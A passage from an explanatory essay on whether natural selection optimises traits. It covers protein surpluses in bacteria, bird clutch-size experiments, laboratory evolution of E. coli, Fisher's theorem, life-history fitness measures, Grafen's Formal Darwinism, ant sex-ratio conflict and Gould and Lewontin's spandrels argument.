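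For most essential proteins, growth continued at its normal rate until the amount of the protein fell below a threshold, and then stopped. About 70 per cent of the proteins were in surplus. A protein that holds the copying machinery on the DNA was about 30 times as abundant as necessary, while one that starts the copying had almost no surplus.

Choi and colleagues explain the surplus as insurance. The number of copies of a protein varies by chance between cells, and running out stops growth, while a few spare copies burden the cell very little. Rare proteins should have the largest surpluses, because their numbers vary more in relative terms and extra copies are less of a burden. An earlier model had predicted this pattern without adjustable parameters, and the experiment confirmed it. Measuring growth only at the natural protein level could not have shown whether cells keep a surplus as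 insurance or make just enough. However, the experimenters only lowered the amounts of protein, so the estimated burden of a larger surplus still comes from the model.

### Adding eggs and chicks to nests

Biologists have long asked whether birds lay the number of eggs that maximises their fitness. By adding chicks to nests, experimenters can show that many birds could raise more young than the number of eggs they lay. These birds might be laying fewer eggs than is optimal, or the experiment might leave out some of the ways a larger clutch reduces fitness.

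Visser and Lessells (2001), in *The costs of egg production and incubation in great tits*, separated these costs by giving females larger broods in three ways. Some received two extra chicks after hatching. Others received two extra eggs at the start of incubation. The rest had to lay and incubate the extra eggs themselves, which the researchers brought about by removing the first four eggs, so that the females laid up to two more. The measure of fitness was

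½ × (offspring that joined the breeding population) + (female's probability of survival)

The half is there because each offspring carries half of its mother's genes, so an extra 0.1 offspring is worth no more than a rise of 5 percentage points in the mother's own survival.

Females given chicks had the highest fitness, followed by those given eggs and then those that had to lay the eggs themselves. The differences came from the females' survival, not from the number of offspring that joined the breeding population. Compared with unmanipulated females, those given chicks or eggs did better and those that had to lay the eggs did worse. An experimenter who had only added chicks would have concluded that great tits lay too few eggs, but the full experiment gives no reason to think so. The comparison with unmanipulated females is less certain than the ranking of the three treatments, because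 in the first year the unmanipulated females had the highest mortality of all, for no known reason.

De Heij, Van Den Hout and Tinbergen (2006), in *Fitness cost of incubation in great tits (Parus major)*, enlarged clutches only during incubation. The parents raised their first brood normally but did worse with their second. In two of the three years, parents that had incubated extra eggs were also less likely to survive locally. In those years, incubation reduced fitness enough to change selection for larger clutches into selection for an intermediate size. In the third year, when few pairs attempted a second brood, the researchers found no loss of survival.

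The length of the study matters as well as the costs it includes. Heggøy, Wanders and Lislevand (*Reduced chick performance makes supernormal clutches maladaptive in a shorebird*, 2026) studied common ringed plovers in Norway, which almost never lay more than four eggs. They added a clay egg to 24 nests and compared these with 22 normal ones. The larger clutches took 26.3 days to hatch, compared with 23.3 for normal clutches, and their chicks were smaller.

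| | Four eggs | Five eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chicks at hatching | 2.55 | 2.87 |
| Chicks surviving their first 10 days | 79% | 51% |
| Expected chicks after 10 days | 2.01 | 1.47 |

These estimates assume the clay egg was as likely to produce a chick as the others. At hatching, five eggs seem 13 per cent better than four, but 10 days later they are 27 per cent worse. (Heggøy and colleagues give 11 and 36 per cent because they express the same differences as shares of the five-egg values.) The experiment may still understate how much worse five eggs are, since no female had to lay the extra egg and no pair had to look after a fifth chick. It also does not show whether the chicks died because the eggs were colder or because their parents were more exhausted. Swapping chicks between nests at hatching would help separate these explanations.

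Great tits and plovers may not be typical. When Winder and colleagues projected lifetime fitness using their average estimate of how a larger clutch affects the parents' survival, the effect was too small to outweigh the extra young, so birds seemed to lay slightly too few eggs. With an estimate near the pessimistic end of the confidence interval, larger clutches lowered fitness in almost every case, so the evidence does not settle whether birds in general lay too few eggs. The projection also counts only the effect on parents' survival, and experiments that add chicks leave out the effects of laying and incubating extra eggs, which determined the result for great tits.

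### Predicting where evolution will go

Experimenters can also use an inferred objective to predict how a population will evolve in new conditions. Dekel and Alon (2005), in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, did this with the proteins that *E. coli* uses to digest lactose, known as the lac proteins. They measured how much the proteins slow growth when there is no lactose to digest, and how much they speed it up when there is. These measurements go into the equation

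g = g₀ − η(Z) + B(Z, L)

where g is the growth rate, g₀ the rate without the proteins, Z the amount of protein, L the concentration of lactose, η the cost and B the benefit.

For example, suppose an amount Z lowers the growth rate by 4Z² per cent and, in a medium rich in lactose, also raises it by 8Z per cent. The net gain, 8Z − 4Z², is greatest at Z = 1. If a poorer medium halves the benefit to 4Z per cent, the best amount is 0.5, and with no lactose it is zero. The predicted optimum therefore depends on the concentration of lactose.

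Dekel and Alon then grew populations at several lactose concentrations, repeatedly transferring a small sample to fresh medium. Within a few hundred generations, the cells evolved to produce about the predicted amounts. This is a stricter test than matching the original strain, because the researchers had calculated several endpoints before the populations reached them. An error in the burden or the benefit would have shifted the predictions, and the researchers could not adjust the objective for each population afterwards.

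*Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* describes a later test that did not depend on formulas for cost and benefit. The researchers measured the optimum directly and created a mismatch between it and the cells' natural regulation. In constant environments, the cells again evolved to the predicted optimum.

Both experiments show that selection can quickly tune the amount of these proteins when faster-growing cells leave more descendants. They are weaker evidence of why wild *E. coli* produce the amount they do. In the example, a wild strain with Z = 1 would be optimal in the rich medium, but inferring that its ancestors lived with that much lactose requires assuming that selection for growth shaped its protein levels. Wild bacteria also encounter lactose only some of the time, so they benefit from being able to switch production on and off. In a constant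 medium, a mutant that had lost this ability could do just as well as one that kept it.

### Evolving bacteria towards maximum growth

Flux balance analysis makes predictions for a whole metabolic network, such as the maximum growth rate of *E. coli*. If the bacteria grow more slowly than this, the objective may be wrong, or the strain may not have had time to adapt to its food. Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002) distinguished between these explanations by letting the bacteria adapt.

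Their model predicted the fastest possible growth for each combination of food and oxygen uptake, and the ratio of oxygen to food that would produce the most cells from the food. On glycerol, the original strain was far from this ratio. The researchers kept it growing on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations, and its growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, cutting its doubling time from 3 hours to about 75 minutes. By then its uptake and growth were close to the predicted optimum. A second population took a slightly different route to nearly the same endpoint. Neither improved further in another 300 generations. The researchers had not adjusted the model to fit either population.

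The endpoint agrees with Towbin and colleagues' result for glycerol, and they cite other evolution experiments in which strains adapting to glycerol lowered their cAMP.

The model requires the rate of food uptake as an input, and for a fixed uptake, maximising growth is the same as maximising biomass yield. It could therefore predict how efficiently the cells would use their food, but not how fast they would eventually grow. On malate, succinate, acetate and glucose, the original bacteria were already at or near the predicted optimum for the food they took up, yet they evolved to grow about a fifth faster, mainly by taking up more food.

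A larger experiment began with strains that each lacked one metabolic gene. *Metabolic gene-deletion strains of Escherichia coli evolve to computationally predicted growth phenotypes* (2004) reports that their growth rates rose by 87 per cent on average, and that the model predicted the final rate for 39 of 50 strains. However, cells can reach the same growth rate using different reactions.

In *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* (2013), Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues therefore compared the reactions themselves before and after evolution. They used 10 populations from the long-running glucose experiment that Zhao and colleagues later analysed with invFBA, seven that had evolved on lactate (a poor food), and six that had evolved on glucose after losing an important gene.

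| Populations | Generations | Food uptake | Dry weight of cells | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 50,000 | +18% | +20% | +45% |
| Lactate | about 900 | +40% | +50% | +112% |
| Missing a gene | 600–800 | +157% | +3% | +172% |

Growth rate should roughly equal uptake times yield, and the averages fit this when yield is measured as dry weight. For the lactate populations, 1.40 × 1.50 is 2.10, close to the measured 2.12.

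The researchers also compared performance, as a percentage of the maximum biomass, before and after evolution. In the lactate populations this figure rose by 8 per cent, and the reactions moved closer to the predicted pattern. In the glucose populations it fell by 0.8 per cent, and the reactions moved further away. Of the 23 populations, all nine that began at about 80 to 90 per cent of the optimum improved, while 13 of the 14 that began at 95 per cent or above got worse.

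Part of this contrast would occur whatever the objective. A strain at 98 per cent has little room to improve, and if measurement error made an ancestor look better than it was, its descendants would seem to decline. The lactate populations also account for much of the correlation. But the glucose populations did not move towards the predicted pattern, even after 50,000 generations. Their dry weight per gram of glucose still rose by 20 per cent, so something outside the measured reactions must have improved.

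The glucose result is evidence against yield as the target of selection, which is unsurprising, since these conditions favour fast growth over saving food. Yield was a useful proxy for growth only while the cells had inefficiencies to remove. The results also weaken the case for the three-objective front from the earlier study of bacterial metabolism, because 19 of the 23 populations ended up further from that front than their ancestors were.

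### Laboratory selection and selection in the wild

Harcombe and colleagues write that any optimality model assumes that selection is the main force shaping the trait, that researchers have identified what selection favours, and that nothing prevents the trait from reaching the optimum. Laboratory evolution makes the first two assumptions easier to defend, because the experimenter sets the conditions. For the same reason, these experiments cannot show that selection favoured the same thing in the wild. Feist and Palsson call the objectives in such experiments "man-made". If experimenters always transfer bacteria while they are growing quickly, the fastest growers take over, whatever conditions their ancestors lived in.

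Natural conditions differ from laboratory ones in ways that could change the optimum. *Taking a Closer Look at Experimental Evolution* (McGrath, 2022) explains that laboratory populations adapt to fairly simple pressures, while natural evolution faces more complex constraints. A 2026 experiment compared the two directly by letting one strain of the soil bacterium *Curtobacterium* evolve in the laboratory and in the field, with and without warming. *Experimental evolution reveals contrasting adaptive landscapes in lab and field environments* concludes that the relationship between genetic changes and fitness differed between the two settings. Soil is patchy, and its temperature changes along with moisture and food, whereas most laboratory cultures are well mixed and kept at constant temperature.

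Laboratory selection can reproduce some of what happens in nature. *Different Levels of Catabolite Repression Optimize Growth in Stable and Variable Environments* compares yeast that evolved in constant or changing food supplies with strains collected from natural habitats. The evolved mutants closely resembled the range of natural strains. The laboratory-evolved yeast that grew fastest on glucose took longer to adjust to another sugar, but this trade-off was weaker among the natural strains. The natural strains differ in many genes, some of which may compensate for the slower adjustment that comes with fast growth. A trade-off that appears within a few hundred generations may therefore not be a permanent constraint.

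Experiments on wild birds avoid the artificial conditions of a culture flask, but they usually cover only a few breeding seasons. De Heij and colleagues would have reached different conclusions about incubation if they had worked only in their third year. To estimate the clutch size that selection favours over the long run, researchers would need to repeat the experiment across good and bad years and weight each result by how often that kind of year occurs.

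## What natural selection maximises, if anything

The idea that selection favours a particular clutch size over the long run assumes that selection pushes a population towards the maximum of some quantity. Every optimality model of an evolved trait needs some version of this assumption. One version is that average fitness rises as a population evolves. Another is that individuals come to act as if each were trying to maximise something. A third is that a particular proxy for fitness, such as lifetime number of offspring or a forager's currency, ends up as high as the constraints allow. One of these claims can be true even if another is false. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch quotes ecology textbooks that take fitness maximisation for granted, although most population geneticists doubt that anyone can justify it.

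### Average fitness

In 1930 the geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection". For a population with separate generations, it states that

change in mean fitness = V/W̄

Here W̄ is mean fitness and V is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variance in fitness that one can predict by adding up the average effects of an individual's genes. A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to show that mean fitness never falls.

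In a simple genetic model, selection can maximise a population's mean fitness while leaving most individuals below the highest possible fitness. Suppose that a human gene has two variants, A and S. People with one copy of each resist malaria, people with two copies of A do not, and people with two copies of S have sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose also that their fitnesses are 1, 0.9 and 0.2 respectively. With random mating, selection brings S to a frequency of 11 per cent. Mean fitness is then 0.91, the highest value these two variants allow. Yet only 20 per cent of people have the fittest combination, because a parent who has it passes it on to only half of his or her children on average.

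Patrick Moran showed in 1964 that when several genes interact, mean fitness can fall even if selection is the only force at work. Selection favours genes that do well in their present combinations, but sexual reproduction then breaks up those combinations.

Competition between individuals can have the same effect. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, work out when a mutation spreads even though it reduces the average number of offspring. Suppose a mutation gives its carrier 10 per cent more offspring at the neighbours' expense, and an individual surrounded by carriers has 30 per cent fewer. Let relatedness between neighbours be 0.1, which is roughly the extra chance that a carrier's neighbour is also a carrier. Carriers have a net advantage of 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7 per cent, so the mutation spreads. Once everyone has it, everyone gains 10 per cent and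 loses 30, so the average number of offspring falls by 20 per cent.

Fisher's theorem survives such cases because it does not describe the total change in mean fitness. On a reading that George Price proposed in 1972, it gives only the change that would occur if every gene kept its present average effect. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, explains the difference by splitting the total change in two. Let W be the fitness of the old type and W′ that of the new one, and let E and E′ be the environments that each creates when it is common:

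total change = (W′ in E − W in E) + (W′ in E′ − W′ in E)

The first bracket is positive if the new type outcompetes the old one. The second is usually negative, because the new type eventually has to compete with its own kind.

In one of Kokko's examples, an environment supports 2 million individuals. Half belong to an ancestral type and half to an evolved type that is 70 per cent fitter. After a round of competition, there are about 1.26 million of the evolved type and 0.74 million of the ancestral type. Once the ancestral type has died out, each evolved individual leaves one descendant on average, as the ancestors did before the evolved type appeared. Kokko also notes that *E. coli* from the long-running glucose experiment outnumber their ancestor in direct competition, but produce fewer, larger cells than the ancestor when the two grow separately.

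Some theorists still interpret Fisher's partial change as the effect of natural selection alone. Birch disagrees because selection changes gene frequencies, and a gene's average effect often depends on those frequencies. The philosopher Samir Okasha suggests reading the theorem more narrowly, as describing selection in a constant environment that includes all the other genes. Birch replies that where genes interact, selection cannot act without changing that environment. The theorem therefore gives no general reason to expect populations to become more productive.

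### Growth rate, lifetime output and crowding

Life-history researchers, who study when organisms should mature and how often they should breed, have mainly used two measures of fitness. R₀ is the average number of offspring an individual leaves in its lifetime, and r is the rate at which a type's numbers grow. If an organism breeds once, at age a, and leaves m offspring, then R₀ = m and r = ln(m)/a.

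Lifetime output and the growth rate r can rank types differently. Suppose type A leaves 2 offspring at age 1 and type B leaves 3 at age 2. Both reproduce asexually, once, and then die. B has the higher lifetime output, but A doubles its numbers every year, while B triples every two years, which is a factor of 1.73 a year. So r is ln 2 = 0.69 for A and (ln 3)/2 = 0.55 for B.

Which type wins depends on how crowding limits the population. If crowding multiplies survival by the same factor s in every year of life, lifetime output is 2s for an A and 3s² for a B, because an A has to survive one year before it breeds and a B has to survive two. If crowding harms only newborns, multiplying their survival by q, the outputs are 2q and 3q.

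An established population grows until its members just replace themselves, which sets the value of s or q. A rare newcomer experiences the same crowding and spreads if its lifetime output is above 1.

| Crowding affects | Established type | Survival factor | Output of a rare newcomer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | A | 0.50 | B: 3 × 0.50² = 0.75 | B dies out |
| Every year equally | B | 0.58 | A: 2 × 0.58 = 1.15 | A takes over |
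| Newborns only | A | 0.50 | B: 3 × 0.50 = 1.50 | B takes over |
| Newborns only | B | 0.33 | A: 2 × 0.33 = 0.67 | A dies out |

A wins when crowding affects every year equally, and B wins when it affects only newborns. Mylius and Diekmann (1995) showed more generally, in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, that the type with the highest r wins if crowding adds the same risk of death at every age, and the type with the highest R₀ wins if crowding multiplies everyone's lifetime output by the same factor.

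According to *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution*, R₀ is the right measure only under stricter conditions than a stable population size, although biologists have often argued that stability is enough. The table shows why, since all four established populations are stable but A wins under one kind of crowding. In each population, the established type has an R₀ of 1 and an r of 0. Selection in these cases maximises the R₀ or r that a type would have without crowding.

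This affects any attempt to infer an objective from a life history. A researcher who assumed that selection maximises R₀, and found a population of A, would conclude that the animals breed too early. But the animals could be at their optimum, in which case the researcher would have made a wrong assumption about how crowding causes deaths.

### When evolution does optimise

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, worked out exactly when a model of evolution maximises anything. They start from a third measure of fitness, ρ(X, E), the long-run growth rate of a rare type X in an environment E. The environment includes every other organism that affects X, and the established population largely determines it. Selection maximises some quantity ψ(X), whatever the constraints on X, only if ρ has the same sign as a sum of two separate terms:

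sign ρ(X, E) = sign [ψ(X) + φ(E)]

A single number ψ must describe how the types differ, and the environment must affect them through a single number φ.

Both kinds of crowding in the example meet this condition. If crowding affects every year equally, a rare B spreads when 3s² > 1, or equivalently when (ln 3)/2 + ln s > 0. An A spreads when ln 2 + ln s > 0. So ψ is r, and φ is ln s. If crowding affects only newborns, B spreads when ln 3 + ln q > 0 and A spreads when ln 2 + ln q > 0, so ψ is ln R₀.

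In an intermediate case, crowding multiplies survival by s in the first year and by √s in the second. B's lifetime output is then 3s^1.5, and its ψ is (ln 3)/1.5, or 0.73, slightly higher than A's 0.69. Here selection maximises neither r nor R₀. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* describes a range of outcomes, with R₀ maximised at one end, where crowding affects only the young, and r at the other.

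Metz and colleagues also prove that whenever evolution maximises ψ, it makes the environment as bad as the organisms can stand. When crowding affects every year, A can persist until survival falls to 0.50, but B needs 0.58. When crowding affects only newborns, B can persist until survival falls to 0.33. In both cases the type that tolerates the worse conditions wins. The same is true of microbes that compete for one nutrient in a steady culture, where the strain that can live on the lowest concentration remains.

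Their condition implies two checks researchers can make without knowing ψ. If a rare X can invade a population of Y, a rare Y must not be able to invade a population of X. If Y can replace X, and Z can replace Y, X must not be able to replace Z.

### Trees and toxins

A trait often pays more or less depending on what other individuals have, which biologists call frequency dependence. Height in trees is an example. Suppose a tree of height h metres, among neighbours of height H, gains

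100 + 4(h − H) − 0.1h²

units of energy a year. The second term is the extra light that it gets by rising above its neighbours, and the third is what it spends on its trunk.

In a stand of 10-metre trees, each tree gains 90 units of energy. A tree of 11 metres would gain 91.9, so taller trees spread. This continues until the trees are 20 metres tall and each gains only 60 units. At that point, a tree of 19 or 21 metres would do slightly worse than the rest. A height of 20 metres is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once it is common, no rare alternative can invade. If selection had maximised the energy the trees gain, they would have had no trunks and gained 100 units each.

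This example does have an optimisation principle in Metz and colleagues' sense. The stable height maximises 4h − 0.1h², the energy advantage of height minus the energy the trunk requires. But the trees never receive that amount of energy, because the advantage disappears once their neighbours are equally tall.

With a small change, no such quantity exists. Suppose trees can be only short or tall. In a short stand, short trees gain 10 units and a rare tall one gains 12. In a tall stand, tall trees gain 6 units and a rare short one gains 7, because some light still reaches it and it uses no energy to grow a tall trunk. Each type can invade the other, so the first check fails. The stand settles at two thirds tall trees, where both types gain 8 units. No ranking of the two heights could predict this mixture, because each type does better than the other when it is rare.

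Three strains of *E. coli* fail the second check because each can replace one of the others, so selection never arrives at a best strain. One strain makes a toxin that kills sensitive cells. A resistant strain outgrows the toxin makers because it does not use resources to make toxin. Sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones because resistance slows growth.

Metz and colleagues conclude that optimisation principles are exceptional, and that they appear so often in published models because modellers choose simple forms of crowding. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, nevertheless find that optimisation models work rather well in practice. They attribute this to researchers having mostly tested the models in the limited range of cases where the approach is valid. Barlow's insect eye is probably one of those cases, because a sharper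 image should help an insect whatever kind of eyes its rivals have. Optimisation is a less safe assumption for traits that members of a species use to compete directly with each other.

### Grafen's programme

Even if a population as a whole maximises nothing, each member might still do as well as it can, given what the others do. A tree in the 20-metre stand cannot improve on its own height. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give this idea a mathematical foundation, in what he calls the Formal Darwinism project. He connects two kinds of equation. The first comes from Price and describes how the average of an inherited score p changes in one generation:

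change in average p = Cov(w, p)/w̄

Here w is an individual's number of offspring, w̄ is the average of w, and p could be the share of an individual's copies of a gene that are one variant. The covariance is positive if individuals with a higher p leave more offspring. The second is an optimality model with a feasible set X and an objective m.

Two concepts join the equations. There is "scope for selection" if some inherited score, real or hypothetical, would change in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if some option in X would spread if an individual had it. Grafen proved four links:

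- If every individual has the best option, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all fall short of the best option by the same amount, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with m.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual has the best option.

In the first version, from 2002, m is an individual's expected number of offspring relative to the average, and individuals do not affect one another. In 2006 Grafen extended the proof to social behaviour by replacing m with inclusive fitness, which William Hamilton introduced in 1964. Inclusive fitness is an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of relatives, with those effects weighted by relatedness. Both versions assume that there is no mutation, inheritance is fair and all individuals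 face the same problem.

Birch's main objection is that a population with neither scope nor potential need not be at a stable equilibrium, and that a stable population can have both. In the sickle-cell example, people at the stable frequency of 11 per cent differ in fitness and most lack the best combination, so there is both scope and potential. If everyone instead had one copy of each variant, everyone would have the best option and there would be neither scope nor potential, but half of the next generation would have two copies of the same variant, and mean fitness would fall from 1 to 0.78. The links also don't establish whether a changing population will approach an optimum, since they hold even for *E. coli* strains that replace one another in an endless cycle.

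Grafen had pointed out the sickle-cell problem himself, and he concedes that such cases may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". He accepts that the links alone do not show when to expect optimal individuals, which would require further assumptions about how populations change. He still maintains that they support a general expectation of something close to fitness maximisation.

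Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" is another defence. He compares an evolving population to a tram that makes several temporary stops before its terminus. The sickle-cell equilibrium is a temporary stop, because a mutation that gave resistance to malaria without causing anaemia would set the population moving again. At the terminus, each individual's strategy is the best response to the others'. Birch accepts the reasoning but notes that it depends on the right mutations occurring and the environment staying the same for long enough, which theory cannot establish. Grafen cannot use this defence as his project stands, because his proofs exclude mutation.

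Lehmann and Rousset are more favourable to Grafen's first result. They regard it as a more detailed justification for optimality models of traits such as eyes and immune systems, whose value depends little on other members of the species. Their objections concern social behaviour. They argue that Grafen's second result requires the effects of an individual's own behaviour and of its neighbours' behaviour simply to add up. If helping at level z reduces the helper's output by c(z) and raises a neighbour's by b(z), and R is their relatedness, then the stable level of helping maximises

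R × b(z) − c(z)

which is easy to interpret. But social effects often multiply. Suppose an individual that helps at level z, with a neighbour that helps at level y, has an output of (1 − z)(1 + 4y), and relatedness is 1/2. The level that no slightly different type can invade is z = 1/6, which maximises

½ ln(1 + 4z) + ln(1 − z)

At the stable level of helping, everyone's output is 1.39. Someone who gave no help would have an output of 1.67, and if everyone helped at a level of 3/8, they would all have 1.56. The stable level therefore maximises neither an individual's own output nor the group's. Lehmann and Rousset see no clear biological meaning in the quantity it does maximise.

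They add that Grafen calculates relatedness from the particular population he starts with. The quantity individuals appear to maximise can therefore change from one population to the next, so it is a poor guide to where evolution will end.

Birch proposes that researchers stop looking for a universal principle. They could instead work out the conditions under which selection would maximise a given quantity, and look for evidence that a trait evolved under those conditions. For types A and B, they would measure how crowding affects survival at each age before choosing between r and R₀.

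### The sex ratio of ants

Under inclusive fitness, members of the same colony can also have different objectives, so it matters whose objective a researcher is inferring. Queen and worker ants, for example, differ over how to divide food between raising young queens and raising males.

Female ants develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones, so a male has only one set of genes, all from his mother. Suppose the queen has mated once and the workers lay no eggs. Half of a worker's genes come from her father, who gives the same set to every daughter. A sister is certain to share these, and has a probability of 1/2 of sharing any gene that the worker got from their mother. A brother has no father, so he can share only the mother's genes. The chances that a given gene in a worker is also present in a sister or brother are therefore

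sister: ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾

brother: ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼

A queen passes each of her genes to a daughter or a son with the same probability, 1/2.

The value of a male also depends on how scarce males are. If the population raises x young queens for every male, each male has x mates on average, and a gene copy in a male is worth x times as much as one in a young queen. A worker gains equally from a sister and a brother when

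¾ = x × ¼

so workers favour a ratio of 3 young queens to 1 male. With fewer young queens than that, an extra sister is worth more to a worker, and with more of them, an extra brother is. For the queen, the condition is ½ = x × ½, so she favours 1:1. If one sex needs more food than the other, the same ratios apply to the food and not to the number of ants.

In 1976 Robert Trivers and Hope Hare compared these predictions with data on 21 ant species, using dry weight to estimate the investment in each sex. The ratio of female to male investment was close to 3:1, as expected if workers control it. They also studied slave-making ants, whose brood is raised by workers captured from other species. These workers are unrelated to the brood and gain nothing by favouring females, so the queen's preference should prevail. The ratio in these species was close to 1:1.

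Richard Alexander and Paul Sherman published a detailed criticism the following year. They pointed out that the ratios varied widely between species and that some of the samples were poor. They also proposed another explanation for the surplus of females: if brothers compete for mates, extra sons are partly wasted, so a queen, like her workers, would favour daughters. Later work showed that dry weight exaggerates the investment in young queens relative to males, and larger data sets gave an average between the two predictions. This could mean that workers and queens share control, that some queens mate more than once, or that brothers compete.

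Jacobus Boomsma and Grafen found a better test, which compares colonies within one population. If a queen has mated with two males equally often, her workers are less closely related to their sisters. The chance of sharing a gene falls from 3/4 to 1/2, while the figure for brothers stays at 1/4. Suppose the population as a whole raises 2.5 young queens per male, so that a gene copy in a male is worth 2.5 times as much:

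| | Value of a young queen | Value of a male | Better to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, queen mated once | 0.75 | 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 | Young queens |
| Workers, queen mated twice | 0.50 | 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625 | Males |
| Queen, in either colony | 0.50 | 0.50 × 2.5 = 1.25 | Males |

If workers control the sex ratio, colonies should specialise in one sex according to how often the queen has mated, whereas the number of matings should make no difference if queens control it. Competition between brothers might explain a surplus of females in the whole population, but it does not obviously explain why colonies would differ in this way.

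Liselotte Sundström found the predicted split in the wood ant *Formica truncorum* in 1994. Colonies whose queen had mated once raised mostly females, and those whose queen had mated several times raised mostly males. Two years later, Sundström, Michel Chapuisat and Laurent Keller reported how this happens in a related species, *Formica exsecta*. Queens laid similar proportions of male eggs in both kinds of colony, but most of the males disappeared before adulthood in colonies whose queen had mated once. This is strong evidence that the workers in those colonies were eliminating their brothers.

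Ulrich Mueller had already tested the theory by experiment in a social bee with the same system of sex determination. He removed the founding queen from some nests, and one of her daughters took over. The remaining workers were then raising a sister's offspring, and a worker's genes have the same 3/8 chance of being in a niece as in a nephew. As predicted, these nests raised a smaller share of females than nests that kept their queen.

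Workers do not always prevail. In 2001 Luc Passera and colleagues swapped queens between fire ant colonies raising mostly males and colonies raising mostly females. The colonies shifted towards the sex raised in their new queen's original colony, even though their workers had not changed. Queens in the male-producing colonies had limited the workers' options by laying few female eggs. A researcher who treated the supply of female eggs as a fixed constraint on what the workers maximise would miss that the constraint served the queen's objective.

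## Whether a good fit shows what a trait was selected for

The studies of wood ants could identify whose objective the sex ratio served because they compared colonies and found that the males were disappearing before adulthood. Often, though, the only evidence is that a trait matches an optimality model. To get from such a match to a claim about evolution, researchers need an argument like the following, where J is the model's objective:

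1. The trait is near the optimum for J.
2. Few of the alternatives would be.
3. Heritable alternatives to the trait existed in the past.
4. Individuals that did better on J left more descendants as a result.
5. Therefore the trait was selected for its effect on J.

A good fit supports the first premise, and calculations about the alternatives can support the second. The premises about heritable alternatives and past reproduction are claims about history, which no optimality model can establish.

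People looking at the same data can disagree even about whether a trait is near the optimum. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, give the example of measured sex ratios in a parasitic wasp. One book said the ratios met the predictions with "incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter". The best answer is to decide before the comparison how large a discrepancy would count as a failure, and then apply a standard statistical test.

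A match also means little if most alternatives would do about as well, as the randomly placed receptors did in the model retina. A comparison set can answer this objection if few of the alternatives in it perform well. In 1975 the physiologist Alan Hodgkin calculated how many sodium channels the squid's giant axon, the nerve fibre that triggers its escape, should have for signals to travel as fast as possible. The channels let in the current that carries the signal, but each one also adds to the charge needed to change the membrane's voltage. The predicted density was of the right order of magnitude. However, Brette notes in *What is computational neuroscience?* that the maximum is flat. Many densities would give nearly the same speed, so something else may have determined the density within that range.

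### River networks and heritable alternatives

A river network can meet the first two premises even though selection had no part in forming it. In 1992 the hydrologist Ignacio Rodríguez-Iturbe and colleagues proposed that river networks take a form that minimises the energy the water loses on its way out of the basin. A stretch of river with length L, flow Q and slope S loses energy at a rate proportional to QSL. Larger rivers have gentler slopes, with S roughly proportional to 1/√Q, so the total to minimise is

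√Q₁ × L₁ + √Q₂ × L₂ + …

over all the stretches. Two streams that each carry 1 unit of water for 10 kilometres contribute 20 to this total. If they join at the start, they contribute 10√2, or about 14. Joining saves energy, but streams may have to take a longer route to meet, and the best network balances the two effects.

Computer-generated networks that minimise this total look much like real river networks. Some of the resemblance is uninformative, because almost any branching network obeys Horton's laws, as James Kirchner showed in 1993. These laws describe how the number and length of streams change from one size class to the next. The variation in drainage area across a network is a more demanding test, and the minimising networks match real rivers on it better than random networks do.

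Rivers do not inherit their shapes, so selection cannot explain the match, but erosion can. A channel that carries more water cuts down faster and so draws in more water from its surroundings. Theorists later showed that a common equation for this process settles into networks in which no small rearrangement would reduce the energy loss. A close fit to an optimum is therefore evidence that some process has reduced J, but that process need not be selection.

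Physical processes can shape organisms in a similar way. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, note that many corals and sponges suit the currents around them largely because the currents mould them as they grow. Genetically identical members of a colony take different shapes in different places, so genes cannot explain those differences. Unlike rivers, however, corals and sponges inherit their capacity to respond to currents, and selection may have favoured it. Researchers can look for inherited differences by raising organisms from different places under the same conditions. If the differences in shape disappear, the surroundings probably caused them.

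Even when variants are heritable, the best one may have failed to spread. Gould and Lewontin note that a new mutation with a small advantage s has a probability of only about 2s of becoming established, because chance eliminates most mutations while they are rare. A mutation with a 1 per cent advantage is therefore lost about 98 times out of 100. This matters less if the mutation recurs often. If it arises 200 times, the probability that at least one copy spreads is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. A variant that needs several rare mutations at once may never arise that often.

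Orzack and Sober defend claims that a trait is locally optimal, meaning that it is the best of the variants available to a particular population, not the best an engineer could imagine. For example, elephants' inability to escape predators by flying is not evidence against the claim that they are the best available size.

### Current use and past selection

The main objection to the premise about past reproduction is that a trait can serve J well without having spread for that reason. Gould and Lewontin illustrate this with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, whose central dome rests on round arches. A dome built this way has to have tapering spaces between the arches, called spandrels, and the artists made use of the four under this dome. Each contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water. The mosaics fit the spaces so well that the building might seem to have been designed around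 them.

Gould and Lewontin suspect that the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* are a similar case. The animal probably used them for something, but they may have shrunk as a side effect of changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Experiments can reveal such side effects. When researchers bred mice for body size alone, brain size increased as body size to the power 0.35, so doubling the body would enlarge the brain by about 27 per cent. Within many species of warm-blooded animals the power is between 0.2 and 0.4, and Gould and Lewontin conclude that this pattern probably doesn't need to be explained by which brain size is best.

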